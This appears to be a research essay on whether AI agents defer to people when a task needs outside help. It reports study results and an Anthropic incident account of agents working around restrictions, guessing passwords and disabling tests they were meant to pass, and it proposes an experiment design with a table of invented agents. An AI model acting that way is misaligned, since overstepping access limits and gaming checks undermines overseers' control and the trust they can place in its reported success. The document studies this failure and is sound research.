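The clearest evidence on deference comes from tasks that an agent cannot finish alone. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took 102 solvable programming tasks and introduced faults, such as making the source code read-only. For each fault, they defined in advance what an agent must have seen to know that it needed outside help. For example, a denied edit plus a failed attempt to change the file's permissions was enough, but a denied edit alone was not.

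Over 19,371 runs with eight models, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of the runs that needed help. In 33.5% of these runs, they kept going until they had used all 80 steps, although the evidence was typically complete after seven or eight. Some guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass, always after the evidence was complete.

Adding a tool for escalating to a person cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The tool gave the agents no new facts about the fault, which suggests that most models had trouble deferring, not detecting the fault. But the tool's instructions described the kind of problem it was for, which may have helped agents recognise one. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, but its success rate after the environment was restored rose from 7.6% to 21.8% when an outside monitor prompted it to review its remaining work.

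Anthropic reported in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that in most of the cases it studied Claude worked around a restriction when it could have stopped. An agent must register an obstacle in some form to find a way around it, so better detection of obstacles alone would probably not have prevented these cases. But the agent may have mistaken a deliberate restriction for a technical fault. In that case it noticed the obstacle but was still wrong about what people wanted, as a robot is when it takes an order to stop for a mistake. Incident reports also can't show how often agents work around restrictions, because they leave out the cases where an agent stopped and asked.

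Chen and colleagues attribute such persistence to training that rewards finished tasks. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not compare models trained with and without that reward.

### An experiment to separate the two failures

An experiment could separate a failure to detect from a failure to defer by controlling what the agent knows. Each task would rest on an assumption, true in half the runs and false in the other half, and the agent could always ask a mentor at a small cost. When the assumption is false, the experimenters would run three versions:

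1. The agent receives no evidence against the assumption.
2. A tool result contradicts the assumption but does not mention it.
3. The same result also states that the assumption is false.

In the second version, the experimenters would also give a copy of the agent its full record up to and including the contradicting result, and ask the copy which of several assumptions still held. The original agent would continue without interruption. The list would include true assumptions so that the copy could not infer the answer from the question.

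Two invented agents show how to read the results:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the mentor with no evidence | 5% | 5% |
| Asks after the contradicting result | 30% | 30% |
| Copy identifies the false assumption | 30% | 95% |
| Asks when told the assumption is false | 90% | 35% |

Both agents ask equally often after the contradicting result, so a benchmark that counted only requests for help would rate them the same. Agent A mostly fails to detect the problem, and predictive checks or an outside monitor could help it. Agent B detects that its assumption is false but continues anyway, so it needs a different fix, such as training that rewards a justified hand-over or a rule that takes the decision away from it. The runs with a true assumption show whether either agent has learned to ask every time. In those runs, the third version would confirm the assumption just as plainly,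 because an agent might otherwise treat any explicit message as a hint to stop.

A harder variant would test misspecification in the strict sense. The experimenters would invent an environment with a rule that contradicts what the model learned in training. The mentor would know the rule, but the third version would report only that the agent's predictions had failed. An agent that asked the mentor only when someone named its mistake would do well in the easier experiment and badly in this one.
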